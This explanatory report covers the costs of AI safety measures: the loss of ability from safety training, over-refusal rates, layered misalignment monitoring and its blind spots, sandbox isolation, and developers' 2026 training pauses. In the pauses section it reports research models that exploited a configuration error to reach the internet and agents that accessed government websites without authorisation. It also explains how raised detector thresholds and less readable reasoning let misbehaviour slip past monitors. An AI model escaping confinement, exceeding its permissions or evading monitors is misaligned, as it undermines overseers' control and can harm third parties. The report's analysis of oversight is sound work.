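Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, the 32-billion-weight s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions. They tried two sets of example answers. SafeChain answers contain long reasoning about the request, while DirectRefusal answers contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal.

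| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

AIME24 and MATH500 test mathematics, and GPQA tests science at doctoral level. DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training, probably because a thousand examples of brief, identical thinking taught it to think briefly about everything. The table also shows that reasoning training had made the model less safe, raising the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

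Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their results vary too much to support a fixed size for the loss. A DeepSeek model the same size as s1.1-32B lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, although its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost little because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, which therefore resembled its own. Each run on s1.1-32B took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, far less training than a developer would do before a release.

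*ThinkSafe* (2026) keeps the training data familiar by steering a model towards refusal and then training it on its own safety reasoning. A model with 0.6 billion weights trained this way was safer than one trained with reinforcement learning, reasoned about as well, and took much less time to train. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic safety material to the data from which the model first learns, and reports a marginal effect on general abilities.

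Sun and colleagues trained models for safety and reasoning together and reported almost no loss of ability. The average score on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93.

But the claim that their method eliminates the tax is too strong. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a drop that the average doesn't show. The training also included mathematics and coding problems, so extra practice may have offset some of the damage from safety training. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same problems without the safety data. Editing the conflicting steps seems to have helped only modestly, since the coding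 score without it was 32.5.

They also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and is the largest model in any of these experiments. On a test designed to expose unsafe reasoning, the share of its responses with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. A loss of about one point is encouraging, but MMLU depends less on long chains of reasoning than the tests on which Huang and colleagues saw the worst losses.

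### Overconfidence

Training can make a model a worse judge of its own answers while barely changing its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven open models before and after post-training on a difficult knowledge test. Accuracy rose in some models and fell in others, by at most three percentage points, but calibration got much worse in all seven. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2 percentage points to 53, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%.

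This overconfidence is a serious problem for a customer who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check, and a test of accuracy alone would miss it. Averaging the raw and finished weights recovered much of the calibration and, in the larger Gemma models, raised accuracy by more than four points over the finished version. But averaging also undoes some safety training, and Hu and colleagues found that toxic output increased as the mixture moved towards the raw model. Their comparison covers everything developers do after the first stage of training, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from safety work.

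### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a different kind of loss, because the model has the ability but doesn't use it. It hardly affects scores on mathematics and coding tests, since few of their questions look dangerous.

Sun and colleagues measured how often models refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Safety training raised their 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on these prompts from 4.7% to 47.7%, but barely changed its reasoning scores. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the refusal rate to 22.3% and lowered the safety score from 99 to 96. The same model trained on SafeChain refused 2% of the prompts, but its safety score was 59. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary use.

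Frontier developers report far lower refusal rates on their own tests. *Section 8*, a set of notes on the system card (safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, says the model refused 0.01% of harmless requests about disordered eating and 0.04% of those related to child safety, where Claude Opus 4.6 had refused 0.67%. The gap between the Mythos Preview figures and 22.3% reflects different prompts as well as better training, so they are not directly comparable.

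Progress in refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones has not been steady. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 kept high rates of harmless responses and had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Separate filters also block some harmless requests, however well the developer has trained the model.

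A model can become safer while refusing fewer harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. A model can improve in both ways by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so at least some over-refusal is a failure of ability that further progress should reduce.

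### The missing comparison at the frontier

Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than those that frontier developers now sell. It is hard to know whether they overstate or understate how much ability frontier models lose. The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models lose less, and Young's theory predicts the same for unrelated skills. But frontier safety training now covers much more than refusals. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. Experiments that train a small model on a thousand refusals are little help in estimating how this broader training affects a model's abilities.

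Comparing one generation with the next also doesn't show how safety training affects capability. When it launched in September, Astra was OpenAI's most capable broadly released model and one of its most robust, but it differs from its predecessor in many ways besides safety training. Its capability might have been higher or lower without that training.

The clearest test would be to finish training one frontier model with and without the safety training, then give both versions the same tests. Developers already have some of what they need. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and its outside evaluators test models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, mainly to learn how dangerous a model could be. Comparing both versions' scores on ordinary mathematics, coding and office work would be the most direct measurement yet of how harmlessness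 training affects a frontier model's abilities. The result would still depend on how the developer used the computing saved by skipping that training, since a fair comparison would use it to train the helpful-only version on something else.

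## What it costs to monitor and confine models

Monitoring and confinement are mostly recurring costs, unlike safety training. Developers have published a few figures for monitoring, which vary widely. They have said much less about what confinement costs, although it may slow research more than monitoring does.

### OpenAI's monitoring layers

OpenAI's monitoring system uses little computing to check everything its models do and much more to check a small part of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing to examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model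 misalignment* (late October 2026) lists the layers as activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

A probe needs little computing because it uses numbers the model has already computed. It takes the list of numbers that represents a token, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. If the list has 10,000 numbers and the model uses 100 billion weights per token, the probe adds about a ten-millionth to the model's arithmetic. In detection tests, probes have performed about as well as mid-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the computing. The later layers of monitoring are ordinary language models that have to read the material again, so they probably account for most of the cost.

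OpenAI's August 2026 estimate of roughly 20% covers the whole system. The company said the cost varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads, but it gave no breakdown by layer. Some of the variation is easy to explain, because a test in which agents attack practice targets is likely to set off more detectors than a test of spreadsheet work, even if the agents behave perfectly in both.

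The percentage applies only to inference, but reinforcement learning also uses computing to adjust the model's weights. If the model's attempts at its tasks took 70% of a run's computing, a 20% overhead on them would add 14% to the run. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If monitored inference made up 30% of that total, the same overhead would add 6% to it.

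OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs. By the time it published the estimate, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It had also recently extended the requirement to all tool-using inference with Astra, its next model. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

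When Astra went on sale in September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the monitoring system now also covers all tool-using work that customers do with Astra, "with significant compute cost", but gave no percentage. The 20% estimate therefore predates a large expansion of the system. The OpenAI spokesperson who said in August that customers would not pay for monitoring was talking about internal research, so OpenAI could keep that assurance and still recover the cost of monitoring customers' work through the price of Astra.

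### Why layers save money

Suppose the monitored run costs 1. Write c₁ for the cost of checking it with the first layer, p₁ for the share of runs that this layer escalates, c₂ for the cost of checking a run with the second layer, and so on. The expected cost of monitoring is

C = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

As an invented example, a detector costs 1% of the run and checks everything. It sends 6% of runs to a reviewer that costs as much as the run itself. The reviewer sends 5% of those to an investigator that costs ten times as much as the run. The total is

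1% + (6% × 100%) + (6% × 5% × 1,000%) = 1% + 6% + 3% = 10%

Without the detector, the reviewer would have to check every run, which would add 100% to the cost of running the model, excluding the cost of the investigator. Sending every run straight to the investigator would add 1,000%.

An investigation after the Hugging Face break-in shows how expensive the deepest checks can be. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI to examine about 1,300 agent transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team spent roughly $400,000 on model use, or about $300 per transcript. The team also had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Developers could not afford to examine every run this closely, but they could afford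 to examine the few that remain unexplained after earlier layers of monitoring.

The saving depends on how often the cheap layers raise false alarms. If one run in 10,000 involves misbehaviour and the detector flags 6% of runs, at most one flag in 600 is correct. Almost all of the later layers' cost then comes from clearing harmless runs. The table varies only the two escalation rates in the invented example.

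| Runs the detector flags | Flags the reviewer passes on | Detector | Reviewer | Investigator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| 6% | 5% | 1% | 6% | 3% | 10% |
| 6% | 10% | 1% | 6% | 6% | 13% |
| 12% | 5% | 1% | 12% | 6% | 19% |
| 12% | 10% | 1% | 12% | 12% | 25% |

Doubling the detector's flags nearly doubles the total cost, from 10% to 19%. If all the extra flags are obviously harmless, the reviewer will dismiss them without adding to the investigator's work, and the total will be 16%. A developer can therefore save more by making the detector more accurate than by making the investigator cheaper. In the original example, halving the investigator's price saves 1.5 percentage points, while halving the share of runs that the detector flags saves 4.5.

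Raising the detector's threshold also lowers the overhead, but the system then misses more misbehaviour, because runs that the detector passes never reach the more expensive layers. If each of three layers catches 90% of the misbehaviour that reaches it, the system as a whole catches about 73%. A low overhead percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether the system is well designed or its threshold is too high.

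### People, interruptions and idle chips

Human reviewers are the most expensive layer per case, but few cases reach them. IT Brief UK reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. If each review cost $500 in staff time (an invented figure), 1,000 reviews would cost $500,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. This estimate excludes the cost of the people who build the monitor and stay on call.

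Interruptions may cost more than the reviews. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. If a false alarm stopped a job on 10,000 chips for six hours, and each chip cost $3 an hour, the developer would lose $180,000 of computing unless it could move other work onto the chips. A 20% overhead on inference would not include this loss.

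False alarms can also cost customers money, even if OpenAI doesn't charge them for monitoring. When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that this can happen to long-running tasks and to work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A stopped overnight job can cost a business far more than the computing it used.

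### Anthropic made its classifiers much cheaper

The best evidence that design can reduce overhead comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a different kind of monitor that blocks dangerous exchanges, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trains these models on examples generated from a written set of rules about what to allow.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The researchers reduced the computing required by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were protecting. The classifiers still added 23.7% to the computing needed for inference, assuming an efficient implementation that stores and reuses earlier calculations. In a random sample of 5,000 customer conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38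 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four designs:

- a version of the older pair of classifiers
- a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together
- a two-stage version, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and a stronger one checks what it flags
- the production system, in which a probe does the first screening, and the probe and a separate classifier judge the flagged exchanges together

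The production system used about a fortieth of the computing of the single classifier and refused 0.05% of customer traffic. Even if the single classifier added 40% to the computing needed to run the protected model, the production system would add only about 1%. It was also the most robust of the four systems when people tried to break them. This is an unusually good result, because improving security, running cost or convenience for customers usually makes at least one of the others worse.

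The drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is harder to interpret. The 2025 figure is an increase over the model's usual refusals in a sample of past conversations, while the 2026 figure is the rate at which the system refused real traffic in its first week.

Anthropic had earlier tested putting a cheap filter in front of its largest classifier. The best filters cut the cost to less than a tenth without significantly reducing performance. The saving is approximate because Anthropic kept the details of its largest model secret for commercial reasons and used illustrative costs in the calculation. Google DeepMind independently arrived at a similar design, in which a probe sends doubtful cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a review of the two companies' papers, notes that Google DeepMind's version reads only what the user writes and deals with cyberattacks, a harder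 subject than Anthropic's. Known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

OpenAI's 20% will not necessarily fall to 1% soon as well. Both companies' classifiers check for misuse by customers, usually in a fairly short exchange about a recognisable subject. OpenAI's system checks whether a model exceeds its authority at some point in a long task, where every individual step may look reasonable. A reviewer has to read more context to judge this, which is expensive.

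### Paying for readable reasoning

OpenAI's investigators rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Keeping that reasoning useful to a monitor also has a cost, which OpenAI's researchers call the monitorability tax. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify something about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

The researchers first used the term in their March 2025 paper on monitoring written reasoning. They argued that developers should not train a model directly on how its reasoning looks, because this could make the reasoning less honest. The tax was whatever improvement a developer gave up by not training the model this way.

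Later OpenAI work measured a monitorability tax in compute. A large model that thinks briefly and a smaller model that thinks at length can reach the same score. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor because it writes down more of the steps, but it uses more compute in total. In an invented example, the large model solves a task in 1,000 tokens with 10 units of compute. The smaller model uses a fifth as much compute per token but needs 7,000 tokens, so it uses 14 units, a monitorability tax of 40%. Leike calculates the alignment tax the same way.

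The longer reasoning also gives the monitor more to read. If reading 1,000 tokens costs 0.5, monitoring costs 0.5 for the large model and 3.5 for the small one. The totals are then 10.5 for the large model and 17.5 for the small one, which is 67% more. A developer that measured only the monitor's overhead would see it rise from 5% to 25% and miss the extra cost of the reasoning itself.

A developer can instead spend more on the monitor. OpenAI's researchers found that a weak monitor watching a strong model does better when it can use more computing, and that the extra computing helps more when the monitor can see the model's reasoning. A developer that lost readable reasoning would therefore probably need more expensive investigators to get the same protection.

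That loss is a real possibility. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much a model can work out without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes, both of which make written reasoning less informative. Models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better or have certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. OpenAI had already found that Astra was less monitorable than Sol.

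### The cost of isolation

A sandbox denies a model things that would often be useful to it. Coding agents normally download software packages, look up documentation and test their work against online services. If they have no internet connection, engineers must provide local copies or do without. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, calls the task "building an offline world". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

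OpenAI began this work in the summer, after the Hugging Face incident. It now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It separated risky jobs from the internet and from other internal networks, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced the permanent access rights of programs and staff. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had taken substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either.

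Sharing machines saves money because teams rarely all need them at once, and isolation gives up some of that saving. Suppose three teams each need 16 machines at their busiest, but together never need more than 36. The developer can buy 36 machines if the teams share, but must buy 48 if each team has its own, a third more for the same work. OpenAI's strictest rules apply to work with Astra, to models built for cybersecurity and to all other cyber-related jobs, so less sensitive research can presumably still share machines.

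Moving existing work into the new environments was slow. OpenAI's staff examined jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and in mid-August a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting. Staff gave priority to safety and alignment research, which made sense for risk but delayed capability research more. Much of the migration work only has to be done once, but working offline will be inconvenient for as long as the rules apply.

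Testing the sandboxes also uses computing power. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the boundaries to find weaknesses before other models do, an effort it describes as "high-compute". Those models could otherwise be writing code or running experiments. The company needs fewer human security specialists as a result, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. If that happens, spending on isolation will shift from salaries to chips, and isolation should become easier to expand along with the rest of the business.

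### Whether the share grows as models improve

The probe, the first layer of monitoring, should take up a smaller share of the computing as models grow. In a standard language model, doubling the length of the list of numbers that represents each token roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer but only doubles the probe's work, so the probe's share roughly halves. The reviewer's share also falls if a reviewer of fixed size is good enough, but it stays about the same if the reviewer has to match the monitored model.

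Better-behaved models also cost less to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. In the invented example, halving the share of runs that the detector flags, from 6% to 3%, would cut the total overhead from 10% to 5.5%. Astra's actual saving may be smaller, because OpenAI counted only the more serious flags. If Astra's reasoning is less informative than Sol's, some of the drop in flags could also reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

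Longer tasks, however, can require more monitoring work per step. Suppose a reviewer checks an agent after every step and rereads the whole history each time. For a task of 100 steps, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, it reads 500,500, about 99 times as many for a task only ten times as long. Storing earlier calculations or reading summaries avoids much of this work, but summaries can leave out important details.

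A developer's total monitoring bill can rise even as the overhead on each monitored job falls, because developers are monitoring more of what their models do. If a company monitors 20% of its computing at an overhead of 20%, monitoring adds 4% to its computing bill. If it later monitors 60% at an overhead of 10%, monitoring adds 6%. OpenAI widened its coverage three times between August and October 2026, so its total spending on monitoring has probably risen faster than its models' use of computing. Once a developer monitors everything, monitoring can keep growing as a share of the computing bill only if the overhead on each job rises. This would most likely happen if models' written reasoning were no longer of much use to monitors, since the developer would then need expensive investigators for many more of its runs.

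## What pauses and delays cost a developer

A false alarm in a monitoring system may stop a training job for a few hours. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held up some of their frontier training for weeks. A company's accounts don't list the cost of lost time, and the company bears only part of that cost.

### Computing, sales, lead and users

A developer that rents chips on long contracts pays for them whether or not they run. Suppose a pause stops 50,000 chips for two weeks and each costs $3 an hour. If they all sit idle, the developer loses about $50 million. If it moves 80% of them to work that is half as valuable as the training, it loses about $30 million. If that work is as valuable as the training, it loses about $10 million, which is the cost of the 20% still idle.

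OpenAI probably had good uses for chips left spare by a training pause. Siddiqui (2026) reported on September 11, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing power. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that existing ones would have enough. Nine days later it paused training again, and any of the paused chips that could run Astra for customers could have earned money. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety when it paused training in August. Those resources count as diverted resources, not as part of the cost of the delay.

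Delaying a model also delays the profit from it. Suppose a new model would bring in $300 million a month more profit than the one it replaces. If its own successor still arrives on the original date, a six-week delay costs $450 million, because the new model is sold for six weeks less. If the successor is delayed by six weeks too, the new model is sold for as long as planned, but the company stays six weeks behind its original schedule. In both cases, the loss depends on the extra profit from the new model, since customers keep paying for the old one during the delay.

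The developer may also lose part of its lead over rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term losses, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's safety practices will spread to other companies, and believes a leading company has more influence over the rest. On that view, a delay that loses Anthropic its lead also reduces its influence over safety, although Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

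Users lose the benefits of a better model while they wait for it. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, gives AI's benefits as one reason for not stopping development altogether. But if only one developer pauses, many of its users can get a similar model elsewhere, so users lose much less than if every developer paused. The developer itself is probably worse off pausing alone than pausing along with its competitors.

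### Why a laboratory can stop one kind of training and continue the rest

Developers first pretrain a frontier model to predict enormous amounts of text. They then train it with reinforcement learning and test it for safety, let their own staff use it, and finally release it. A large developer usually has several models at different stages, and its researchers also run many small experiments.

The stages of training carry different risks. During pretraining a model only predicts text, so it has no tools to attack anything with, although a thief might want a copy of its weights. During reinforcement learning a model may run code and use tools, and the training rewards it for finishing tasks, sometimes in ways nobody intended. A hole in a sandbox is therefore a good reason to stop reinforcement learning and tests with tools, but a weak reason to stop pretraining. If protection against theft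 is poor, a developer has good reason to postpone pretraining a more powerful model but need not stop experiments on existing models.

A pause in one stage delays the finished model less if the next stage was not ready to begin anyway. Suppose pretraining should finish on March 1, but the staff and chips for reinforcement learning are busy with another model until April 1. If pretraining starts six weeks late, it finishes on April 12, and reinforcement learning begins only 11 days later than planned. If the staff and chips had been free on March 1, the release would have been delayed by the full six weeks.

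A developer can also use a delay to improve the training run. Researchers keep finding better training methods in small experiments, and more chips may arrive. The model that starts training in January may then be better than the one that would have started in November, which would recover part of the loss.

Some pauses disrupt more work than their length suggests. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code. The restriction would have affected researchers who rely on models to write and test software, even if their projects had nothing to do with the incident.

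### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company continued smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before starting the largest run.

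OpenAI gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about Astra, which was then unreleased. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said that recent tests and expert assessments had left the company unable to rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities.

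The hold on the largest run had no announced end, so it may have cost more than the two-week pause. But the smaller runs were still commercially useful, because even without safety concerns, a developer would want to know how a model behaves in small runs before paying for its largest one.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were taking measures such as slowing some releases or offering models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. Anthropic said at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

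### The September pause and the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that the company's monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI added safeguards before resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

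The pause did not stop OpenAI from selling new products. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at about the time the pause began. Those models had already been trained, so halting the training of their successors didn't affect the launches.

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was of a different kind. OpenAI said on September 28 that it would hold back the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", in the words of Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar, relying on the Wall Street Journal, described the launch as cancelled. By then OpenAI had spent most of the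 money and computing needed to make the model, so the main loss was the revenue the model would have earned.

That loss was probably limited. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer for an improvement on GPT-6 Astra. They might have had both models by November if the earlier one had met the standard, but two such close versions would have competed mostly with each other.

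OpenAI expects some waiting to become routine. During the September pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company has since said that its stronger evidence requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to proceed. The documentation requirement need not add much time if staff can prepare most of the material while training and other experiments continue, but it will add more if the evidence can come only from finished tests on the latest version of the model.

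### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its delay on November 30. In a passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. It would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This is probably the delay that Anthropic had described in its prospectus earlier in the month as a precaution against theft.

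Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month gap between two American companies, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

This comparison assumes that the whole company stood still during the delay. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its time and computing on their later training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a false announcement would be deceptive enough to bring out a whistleblower. That is a fair reason to believe the delay is real. But a real delay can still set Anthropic back little if it falls at a convenient point in the schedule, and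 only Anthropic knows whether this one did.

### How much capability a delay costs

If a developer's capability doubles every d months, a complete stop of t months leaves it at

2^(−t/d)

of where it would otherwise have been. Without a delay, capability after m months is 2^(m/d) times its starting level. With a delay, the developer has had only m − t months of progress, so its capability is 2^((m−t)/d) times the starting level. Dividing the delayed figure by the original one gives the formula. Capability here could be the length of the tasks that a model completes.

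A six-week delay (about 1.5 months) leaves a developer whose capability doubles every four months at 2^(−1.5/4), or 77%, of the capability it would otherwise have had, a shortfall of 23%. If capability doubles every two months, the shortfall is 41%.

| Complete stop | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 6 weeks | 12% | 23% | 41% |
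| 3 months | 23% | 41% | 65% |

When progress is faster, the same delay loses the developer more capability, because each lost week would have brought more improvement. Halving the doubling time has the same effect as doubling the delay. In calendar time, though, the developer is six weeks behind in every column.

By the same formula, a company three months ahead of its rival is about 1.7 times as capable if capability doubles every four months. If the company stops completely for six weeks and the rival doesn't, its advantage falls to 1.3 times. With a two-month doubling time, the same pause reduces its advantage from 2.8 times to 1.7 times.

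A 41% shortfall in capability does not mean a 41% fall in revenue. Many customers would hardly notice the shortfall, because the current version already does their tasks well. But a customer whose task is just beyond the current version might buy nothing, or buy from a rival whose model can do it.

The figures in the table are also upper estimates for a partial pause. Suppose the paused work accounts for a share f of the company's progress, and the rest continues as before. The shortfall is then

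1 − 2^(−ft/d)

If pretraining accounted for 30% of progress, delaying it by six weeks would leave capability 7.5% lower at a four-month doubling time and 14% lower at a two-month one. Pretraining's true share of progress, f, is hard to know. Pretraining produces occasional large gains, so delaying it might make no difference for some months and then a large difference all at once.

Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks the effect of Anthropic's delay is much smaller still. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he used a forecasting model to estimate that delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. He suspects this is a slight underestimate. Two and a half days out of 42 gives an f of about 6%, so the shortfall is about 1.5% if the doubling time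 is four months and 3% if it is two.

Lifland estimated a larger effect for another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. In Lifland's model, keeping this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait is shorter than six weeks, but it would recur with every such model and would restrict the use of AI in research, which can speed up all the later stages at once.

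These forecasts are very uncertain, but Lifland's reasoning about the pretraining delay seems sound. Amodei's six weeks may be a good estimate of how late one model will be, but an estimate of lost progress has to account for the company's other work in the meantime. Lifland meant his low figure as a criticism, since he wants developers to slow down far more. A shareholder would welcome it, because Anthropic would have gained six weeks to protect its weights and lost only a few days' progress.

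### Fast progress during the pauses

Progress was very fast in 2026, despite the pauses and the safety work around them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine only part of the case. If capability used to double every four months, it would double every two at the new pace, and a complete six-week stop would leave it 41% lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with 23% at the old pace.

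OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. In November 2026 the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute and data, would suggest a slowdown. But the sevenfold figure can't be used in the delay formula, because a given fall in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage gain in ability.

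The two companies also stayed among the leaders. On November 17 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second in its Intelligence Index. OpenAI had by then paused some of its training twice in about three months and held back a model, yet it remained in the leading group. This is evidence against the view that a developer who stops for a few weeks will quickly lose its place there.

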